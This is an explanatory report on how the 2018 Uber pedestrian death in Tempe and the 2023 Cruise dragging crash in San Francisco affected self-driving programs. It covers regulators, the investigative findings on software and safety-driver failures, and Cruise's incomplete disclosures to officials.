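# Autonomous vehicle programs after the 2018 Uber and 2023 Cruise crashes

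## Driverless-car programs, their licenses and the two crashes

Several dozen companies have tried to build self-driving cars for ordinary American streets, many hoping to run driverless taxi services. Two crashes stand out. In March 2018 a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. State authorities suspended both companies, and both later gave up their programs. Uber agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, and GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in late 2024.

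Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept expanding. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A month later, Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put its fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. It is harder than this sequence of events suggests to establish which programs the two crashes delayed, and by how much.

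### From test car to paid service

An automated driving system is the set of sensors and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car without human input. Uber's test cars carried cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and they could drive themselves only on routes that the company had already mapped. Many new cars have driver assistance, which looks similar. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explains the difference in its final report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Driver assistance may hold a lane or brake in an emergency, but a human has to watch the road the whole time. An automated driving system does all of the driving, even if only in certain places or in good weather, so a company can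 eventually take the human out of the car.

Companies work up to that point in stages. They begin by testing with a safety driver, an employee in the driver's seat who must take over when the system fails. California requires companies at this stage to train their safety drivers, test the system in controlled conditions before using public roads, and report crashes. They may not charge passengers. The next stage is driverless testing, in which nobody sits in the driver's seat and remote staff monitor the car. When a driverless car cannot continue safely, it must be able to perform a minimal risk maneuver, which usually means stopping or pulling over to the curb. The last stage is deployment, or service to the public. A car that carries paying passengers at this stage is called a robotaxi.

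The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment, and few companies have received the last two. Around the time the state began allowing those two, on April 2, 2018, 50 manufacturers held permits to test with a safety driver, according to CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. By January 2019, the NTSB counted 62 such permits, one driverless testing permit, held by Waymo, and no deployment permits. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing that June, reports that six companies had ever received a driverless testing permit and three had received a permit to deploy without a human driver.

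California now requires companies to go through the stages in order, which it did not do for most of this period. Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary-sized car must test with a safety driver, then without one, and complete 50,000 miles at each stage before applying for deployment.

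### Who can stop a program

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate how people operate them on public roads. A self-driving car fits this division badly because the driver, whom a state would normally license, is now part of the vehicle. In 2019, the NTSB warned that weak federal and state policy left the public exposed to unsafe testing.

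In California the DMV has the most direct power, since it can suspend or revoke the permits a company needs to operate on the road. Under the version of the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit* in force in 2023, it normally had to give 15 days' written notice but could act immediately if road safety required it, as it did with Cruise. Such a suspension has no set length. The department said in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it had given Cruise the steps for reinstatement and would not approve reinstatement until the company had completed them to its satisfaction. The order suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but left its permit to test with a safety driver.

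Until 2026 the DMV had no milder penalty. When Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections in August 2023, the department did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly. The 2026 rules let the department itself limit the number of cars or where, how fast and in what weather they drive.

A robotaxi company in California needs a second license, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees passenger service. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, companies with a DMV testing permit could apply from May 2018 to carry passengers free of charge, and those with a DMV deployment permit could apply from November 2020 to charge fares. Each CPUC program requires the matching DMV permit, so a company that loses its DMV permit is no longer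 eligible for the CPUC program. The CPUC can also bring its own proceedings. In December 2023 it ordered Cruise to show why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information about the San Francisco crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes that order in the internal review that Cruise (2024) filed with the commission. The DMV's new rules do not change the CPUC's requirements, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

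Arizona required far less. When Uber began testing there, the state had no application process, and a 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. On March 1, 2018, 17 days before the Tempe crash, Governor Doug Ducey signed a new order. It required companies that wanted to run cars with nobody inside to send the state's transportation department a written statement that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely after a failure, and satisfied the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The department had no procedure for checking these statements. Uber filed nothing, because companies that kept a person in the car did not have to. The state could still halt testing, and on March 26 Ducey directed the department to suspend Uber's. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, quoted in Fortune (2018),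 he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle standards and can act against safety defects anywhere in the country. In 2019 it had no standard for automated driving systems, but it invited developers to submit voluntary safety reports, and the NTSB found that 16 had done so. In practice, NHTSA has regulated these systems through investigations and recalls. It opened an investigation into Cruise in October 2023 and received the company's recall notice the following month. The recall covered 950 units (*NHTSA Recall #23E086000*). For the recall, Cruise sent corrected software over the air to the cars it was testing with safety drivers and undertook to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

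The NTSB investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them. After the Tempe crash, it recommended that NHTSA make the voluntary safety reports mandatory and evaluate them, and it asked for a response within 90 days (NTSB, 2019).

Uber and Cruise also paused their programs voluntarily, which stopped their cars in places the state suspensions did not cover. Arizona's order applied only in Arizona, so it did not affect Uber's cars in Pittsburgh or Toronto, and California's did not affect Cruise's cars in Texas. Any count of the time lost therefore has to separate regulators' suspensions from the companies' voluntary pauses, even if the companies paused under pressure.

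### The two crashes

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo SUV operated by Uber was driving itself on a test route in Tempe at 45 mph, with a safety driver at the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The automated driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. The safety driver was looking down toward her phone until about a second before the collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Uber stopped its self-driving operations in every city immediately after the crash. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributor. According to the Pew Research Center's *Americans had concerns about self-driving cars before fatal Arizona accident*, people at the time believed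 it was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car.

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, threw her into the next lane and drove off. A driverless Cruise car in that lane struck her at about 18.6 mph and stopped. Its software wrongly registered the collision as a side impact, and the car moved again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. This pullover, a type of minimal risk maneuver, added to the harm. She survived with serious injuries. The DMV suspended Cruise three weeks later, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information, which Cruise disputed.

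| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2018 | Arizona's governor signs the order on cars with nobody inside |
| March 18, 2018 | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe; Uber halts all its testing |
| March 26, 2018 | Arizona suspends Uber |
| April 2, 2018 | California opens driverless testing and deployment to applicants |
| December 2018 | Uber resumes testing on public roads, with two employees in each car |
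| December 2020 | Uber agrees to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora |
| June 2022 | Cruise starts charging for driverless rides in San Francisco |
| August 10, 2023 | The CPUC allows Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco |
| October 2, 2023 | A Cruise car drags a pedestrian in San Francisco |
| October 24, 2023 | The California DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits; Cruise halts driverless operations nationwide within days |
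| Late 2024 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxi service |
| April 28, 2026 | California adopts new rules with graduated penalties |
| October 2026 | Waymo's fleet stands at about 4,000 cars |

Uber and Cruise were in very different positions when their cars crashed. Waymo was probably the company furthest along in 2018, since as of January 2019 it was the only one with a permit for driverless testing in California. Uber was still testing with safety drivers, though on a large scale, in Tempe, Scottsdale, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto. Its cars had made about 50,000 trips around the 11.2-mile loop where the crash happened, or about 560,000 miles.

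By the autumn of 2023, Cruise was one of the two leading driverless-car programs. It had offered driverless rides in San Francisco since September 2021, and the CPUC's 3-to-1 vote in August 2023 gave it the same right as Waymo to charge for them there. Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, reported 400 Cruise cars in San Francisco and another 200 in Austin, Houston and Phoenix. That may overstate the number on the street at any one time, because Cruise had agreed in August to cut its fleet. The recall figure of 950 is higher, presumably because it included cars that Cruise was testing with safety drivers.

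### Company delay and industry delay

Company delay is the time lost by the company whose car crashed. Industry delay is how much later the whole industry reaches a given milestone because of the crash. A crash can cause a long company delay without causing any industry delay.

How much a crash delays the industry depends on the milestone. The date of the first sale of driverless rides to the public in a large city depends on the fastest company, so a crash that shuts down a company behind the leader does not change it. Such a crash can delay a milestone based on the industry's total number of cars. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. If Cruise had survived and kept only the 600 it had in 2023, the two companies together would have passed 4,000 when Waymo had 3,400. The industry would then have reached that total earlier, by the time it took Waymo to add its last 600 cars. The difference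 would be larger if Cruise had kept growing, and smaller if Waymo gained riders, engineers or investment that would otherwise have gone to Cruise.

A crash may also slow companies that had no part in it, because regulators tighten the rules for everyone or because investors and passengers become wary. Reilly Brennan, a venture capitalist who invests in transportation, told Hull and Welch that successes belong to individual companies but "all failures are shared as a group." If he is right, the industry could lose time even when the leader's cars are not at fault.

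Measuring either kind of delay requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the crash. Cruise's closure does not by itself show that the crash ended the company. Cruise had already spent $1.4 billion in 2023 by late October, and an owner might stop covering such expenses even without a crash. GM kept funding Cruise for about a year afterward. Uber was back on public roads nine months after the Tempe crash and kept its self-driving unit for another two years. The DMV based Cruise's suspension partly on what the company had told officials, so Cruise's conduct after the crash may have caused some of the lost time.

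Companies also left the field without any comparable crash. The NTSB counted 62 holders of California permits to test with a safety driver in January 2019. The California State Assembly counted 36 in June 2026, though it puts the peak at 58 rather than 62. Over the whole period, the Assembly found that the DMV had taken action against only two companies, Cruise and the robotaxi developer Pony.ai. Most of the companies that dropped out must have had other reasons, such as cost, slow technical progress or a merger, and Uber and Cruise faced those pressures too.

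The crashes may still have mattered a good deal. A suspension can put a company that is already short of money out of business, or bring forward a closure that was coming anyway. If Cruise would have shut in 2027 without the crash, for instance, the crash caused only the loss of the years between 2023 and 2027.

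## What investigators found about the 2018 death in Tempe

Uber's time off the road depended partly on what had gone wrong in Tempe, and the car had recorded most of it. Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had detected. Investigators used these to reconstruct the final seconds and compared the result with video of the safety driver and her phone records. They also checked Uber's figures for the car's speed and movement against Volvo's own recorders, and the two agreed. But they had only Uber's data to show how the software had interpreted the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg.

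### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software first classified each object near the car as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle, or "other" if it could not identify the object. It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

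This design had two weaknesses that mattered in Tempe. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it ignored the object's earlier positions. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could infer from a person's movement that they were crossing elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

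| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
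| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right. A continuous record of her positions would have shown this, but the software discarded the record each time it reclassified her. When it kept one classification long enough to build a short history, it predicted that she would travel up the neighboring lane in the same direction as the car, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. That plan was no longer workable 0.3 seconds later.

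The car slowed from about 45 mph to 39 mph before it hit her because its test route turned right at the next intersection, not because it was reacting to her. The software had begun planning to slow down for the turn 3.6 seconds before impact. The safety driver turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, too late to change anything, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

### Why the car did not brake hard

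Once the software recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed its response for one second, as designed. Uber called this "action suppression." It defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (about 0.7 g) or braking force that built up faster than a set limit. The company worried that the car would brake violently for something that was not there. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began.

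After the pause, the software applied its maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle such cases.

Other parts of the design probably did more damage than the one-second pause. Uber's software let braking increase by only 5 meters per second squared each second. At that rate, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have lost roughly 8 mph and hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. The car could brake much harder, at an average of 0.92 g on that road according to Tempe police. The system had already lost more time in the 4.4 seconds before the pause, when the sensors had detected Herzberg but the software had not identified her as crossing.

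The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake controller could not prioritize between commands if both systems sent them.

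Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems running, varying Herzberg's possible movements across 20 runs. The brakes prevented the collision in 17 runs and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. Thatcham Research, a British organization, got similar results in a physical test on a closed course, where an ordinary XC90 of the same model year either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

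### One employee instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The safety driver watched the road, and a colleague in the passenger seat used a laptop to log anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simpler and gave both jobs to the safety driver. The company told investigators that this allowed it to run more cars. But the safety driver now sometimes had to look at a screen instead of the road, with nobody in the passenger seat to notice if she stopped paying attention.

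The safety driver in the Tempe crash, Rafaela Vasquez, had driven the same loop 73 times with the automated system on. On the night of the crash, she was looking down toward the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving. According to the NTSB, she had put her personal phone there. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

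Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided her or at least hit her more slowly. In video from the car's forward-facing cameras, she emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact. But investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much brighter than the recording, with enough light from the streetlamps to see someone crossing.

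The NTSB treated Vasquez's inattention as a typical case of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that almost always works. The research it reviewed found that people get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer, so improving a test car can make its safety driver less reliable. The agency has held to this view. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, a 2026 speech about two Ford cars with driver assistance, NTSB chair Homendy argued that people are badly suited to supervising automation.

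Uber had good reason to expect safety drivers to use their phones. Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban, fired nine and retrained the other nine. But it checked the videos infrequently, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of Vasquez before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

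### Probable cause and earlier crashes

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers, and no adequate measures against their complacency. It traced all three to the company's safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. Its head of operations was also supposed to manage safety, but had no experience doing so.

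The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department as factors in the crash. Herzberg had enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgment, and state law required her to give way to traffic. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the median also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. It was foreseeable that someone would cross there, and Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers. The drivers the NTSB interviewed had encountered them on the job.

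Uber's earlier crashes gave less warning than one might expect from their number. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, a passerby damaged a stopped car. In the other two, the Uber car struck a bent post that stuck out of a bicycle lane, and it hit a parked car after the safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. None of the Uber cars hit a pedestrian. Judging whether 37 was a high number would require the fleet's total mileage, and even then a count of collisions would not have revealed that the software lost track of people crossing away from crosswalks.

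### The criminal cases and the argument over blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office, which took the case because Tempe's own county had a potential conflict of interest, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, KQED reported. On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The offense was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanor if she completed probation.

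Her lawyers disputed part of the NTSB's account. They said the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a second phone on her knee. She had told the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no activity. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested these accounts.

Vasquez's guilty plea settled Vasquez's own criminal liability but did not address Uber's, so Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* reads too much into the plea when it treats it as showing that the human was to blame. Uber had reached a settlement by the end of March 2018, which, as Fortune (2018) noted, removed the chance of a civil court setting a precedent on liability. No court had to decide how much responsibility a company bears when it puts one person in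 charge of an autonomous vehicle.

Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, argued at her sentencing that Uber should share the blame because, without a second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had a single job, to watch the road. The NTSB's findings lent support to both arguments. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phone use, and she chose to stream a show. But Uber had removed the second employee, switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and built software that relied on the driver in emergencies, while seldom checking that drivers were paying attention. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that both Uber and the driver had become complacent, and that Uber had decided it could do without the second person because the tests were going so well.

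The objection that the NTSB blamed Vasquez for Uber's decisions is a fair criticism of the order in which the agency listed the causes. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death or made the crash less severe, but so would Volvo's brakes, if the tests are right. Calling one the probable cause and the other a contributing factor makes Uber's part look smaller than the evidence suggests. The objection is less fair to the report as a whole, because most of its findings concern Uber and its regulators. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars using its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

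The ranking also matters for the question of delay. If distraction had been the whole problem, Uber could have replaced the safety driver and carried on, but it changed much more.

### What Uber changed

Uber commissioned an outside review and conducted its own. By the time it returned to public roads in December 2018, it had changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It had also removed the one-second pause. The car could now brake hard to soften a collision it could not prevent, and braking could build up four times as fast. Volvo's warning and emergency braking now stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority when both tried to brake. Uber therefore took at most nine months to solve the two technical problems that had justified switching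 off Volvo's systems.

Uber also went back to two employees per car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could sit in the driver's seat for more than four hours per shift. Uber set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager and started work on a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. It expected this work to take four to five years.

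Uber tested whether its new software would have saved Herzberg by running a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. It reported that the software classified her correctly from about 290 feet away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking in time to avoid her. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber ran the test itself on a case its engineers had studied for months. Uber also told investigators that removing the pause had not produced more false alarms, but its cars were then driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. In Tempe they had driven at up to 45 mph.

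### What happened to the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations, including the two to NHTSA on mandatory safety reports. In two more, it asked Arizona to require each company to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive safety drivers, and to have experts review the application before issuing a permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to urge other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish its safety management system.

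NHTSA turned down the request for mandatory reports within three months. NHTSA (2020) argued that voluntary disclosure was the quickest route to transparency and that developers had not agreed on how to judge the safety of an automated driving system from such information, a real difficulty that the NTSB had acknowledged. But the voluntary reports were of little use to anyone trying to check a test program. Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, said that some of them "read like marketing brochures," according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). Jennifer Homendy, then an ordinary board member, blamed the federal government and Arizona for failing to regulate testing, as reported in FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

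In a letter to another federal agency, the NTSB (2023) listed NHTSA's response to both recommendations as unacceptable. More than three years after the report, it was still waiting for Arizona to respond. It had closed the recommendation to the state officials' association as acceptably completed, though this only required the association to inform and encourage its members. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* dates that closure to December 2020 and the closure of the recommendation to Uber to April 2024. Uber had sold the unit by then, so the closure does not show that anyone finished the safety management system. The page gives no closing date for the four recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona.

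Federal policy on this point has since stayed largely voluntary, so the recommendations that would have bound the whole industry, and might have slowed it, mostly did not take effect. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary framework for evaluating automated vehicles. A later NHTSA notice, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, lists removing regulatory barriers among the aims of the government's April 2025 policy. State rules still vary widely, with limited guidance from NHTSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

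### What the investigation shows about delay

The NTSB's findings give a good idea of what Uber had to repair, but they do not show that the repairs needed nine months. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, notes that Uber had been planning some technical and operational changes before the crash, so the time it spent on those was not all lost. But Uber resumed testing with a much smaller program than the one it had stopped, and its safety management system was still years from completion. Counting only the months until its first car returned would understate the disruption.

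The NTSB also did not decide when Uber could return. Its investigators raised safety problems with the company during the inquiry, but the final report appeared 11 months after testing had resumed. Pennsylvania published guidance for test programs in July 2018, and Uber obtained an optional permit from the state. State officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance, which asked companies testing above 25 mph to use a second employee or give a lone safety driver extra training. All six companies testing in Pennsylvania applied for the permit, and the state asked each for more information before granting it.

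This is the clearest sign in the NTSB's report that the crash affected other developers. The agency did not examine whether the extra paperwork slowed them, whether rival companies postponed their launches, or whether investors held back money. The parties to its investigation were Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transportation department.

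## What investigators found about Cruise's 2023 crash and its disclosure

The fullest public account of the San Francisco crash comes from two firms that Cruise hired, whereas a federal agency reconstructed the Tempe crash. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, studied why the car behaved as it did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel studied what the company told officials and reporters afterward. Their reports are 86 and 109 pages long, and Cruise submitted them together to the CPUC in January 2024.

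Investigators found two failures, one in the car's software and one in how Cruise reported the crash. The software failure alone would have delayed Cruise's return only until the software was repaired. Because of the reporting failure, its return also depended on whether the DMV trusted the company again.

### How the car came to drag the woman

The Cruise car and the Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. About two seconds after the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and then threw her in front of the Cruise car. The police later cited both her and the Nissan's driver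 for traffic violations and found the driver most at fault.

The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian for about 36 seconds by then, and its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route, not with each other.

The Cruise car was about 21.5 feet from the point of impact when the pedestrian landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. By then the software was recognizing her as a pedestrian only intermittently. About half a second after she landed, it sent a braking command because it had detected something in the road, but the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before hitting her. The left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped, and about a twentieth of a second later it started moving again.

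Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car it registered the impact. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had registered a frontal impact, but after a side impact it could drive on to the outermost lane and stop there. The software located an impact by where its sensors had last tracked the other object. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

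Even so, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, and the software searched for another place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never identified them.

The car stopped after 20 feet because its software mistook a difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor, according to the timeline in software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. The speeds differed because one wheel had begun to spin against the woman's leg. Without the apparent sensor fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

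### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software malfunction. It concluded that the Cruise car's first impact with the woman might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. A driver typically needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and just over another second to stop at that speed.

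The conclusion about human drivers follows from those figures, but the one about the software is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane. If it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, it would have had another two seconds. Cruise went further than Exponent in its public summary of the findings, writing that the car "unavoidably struck her."

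Koopman (2024), a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, judges the car less favorably in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He points out that it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Koopman also objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard, sometimes judging the car as a machine with exceptional reflexes and sometimes as an ordinary human driver. This objection is strong because companies promote these cars partly on how fast they react, and the fact that a human would have hit her does not show that the car did all it could.

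The car's next actions are much less open to dispute. Exponent itself concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for Cruise's remote staff, who connected within five seconds but found it already pulling over. He suspects that Cruise designed it to move so quickly because the company had been heavily criticized for cars that blocked traffic. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because stalled cars had contributed to the cut in Cruise's fleet two months earlier.

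Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash showed that this depends on the driver paying attention. But the event in Cruise's crash would have been much more obvious to a person in the car than the one Uber's driver missed.

On November 2, 2023, Cruise filed a recall of 950 units to address the second movement. It described the defect as pulling over after a collision when the car should stay put, and said its new software would have kept the car still on October 2. The defect it described did not include the late braking or the failure to react to a collision in the next lane. By its own account, Cruise had a remedy for the dragging within a month of the crash, but it had not fixed everything Exponent and Koopman identified.

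### Who at Cruise knew, and when

Some contractors had evidence of the dragging on the night of the crash. According to notes from Cruise's first internal review, one remote operator in Arizona saw the woman on the hood and heard "the bumps," while another saw the car already pulling over. In San Francisco, a contractor took more than 100 photographs and videos of the scene and noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any of this reached Cruise's own employees that night. Cruise first classed the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade it. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise had called them.

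The managers handling the crisis had a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging, and they were preoccupied with press coverage. The fire department had announced that it found a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle but had not mentioned the Nissan, and early news stories blamed Cruise. More than 200 employees joined an online "war room" at some point, and the work there soon became almost entirely about correcting those stories. At 12:53 a.m. on October 3, Cruise issued a press statement about the Nissan's role.

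A 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody at Cruise received a notification about it until 6:28. Meanwhile, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, had worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He told the 77 people in the war room's message channel at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 people attended a 6:00 meeting where it was discussed.

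At 6:25 the chief operating officer passed the news to six senior colleagues, including Kyle Vogt, the chief executive. Vogt replied by suggesting a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, according to messages Luu transcribed. The senior leadership team discussed the dragging at 6:45, more than three hours before the first meeting with officials.

At another meeting just after noon, engineers showed the senior leaders a chart of the car's movements, and the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case," an event so rare that it revealed little about the cars' general safety.

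### What Cruise told officials and reporters

| Audience on October 3 | What Cruise showed | What it said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, into the afternoon | A 21-second clip that ended at the impact | That the car had stopped completely right after the impact |
| Mayor's office, 10:05 a.m. | The full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The full video, which kept freezing or going blank | Nothing |
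| DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed; most Cruise attendees say the full video | Nothing explicit |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m., by phone | Nothing; Cruise says it offered the video, and the CPUC's analyst denies it | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times, without problems | Confirmed it when officials asked |

Cruise planned to play the video for officials and answer their questions. This could work, as it did at the afternoon meeting with city officials, when one of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath and Cruise said yes. Two of the Cruise employees present had never seen the video before, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning."

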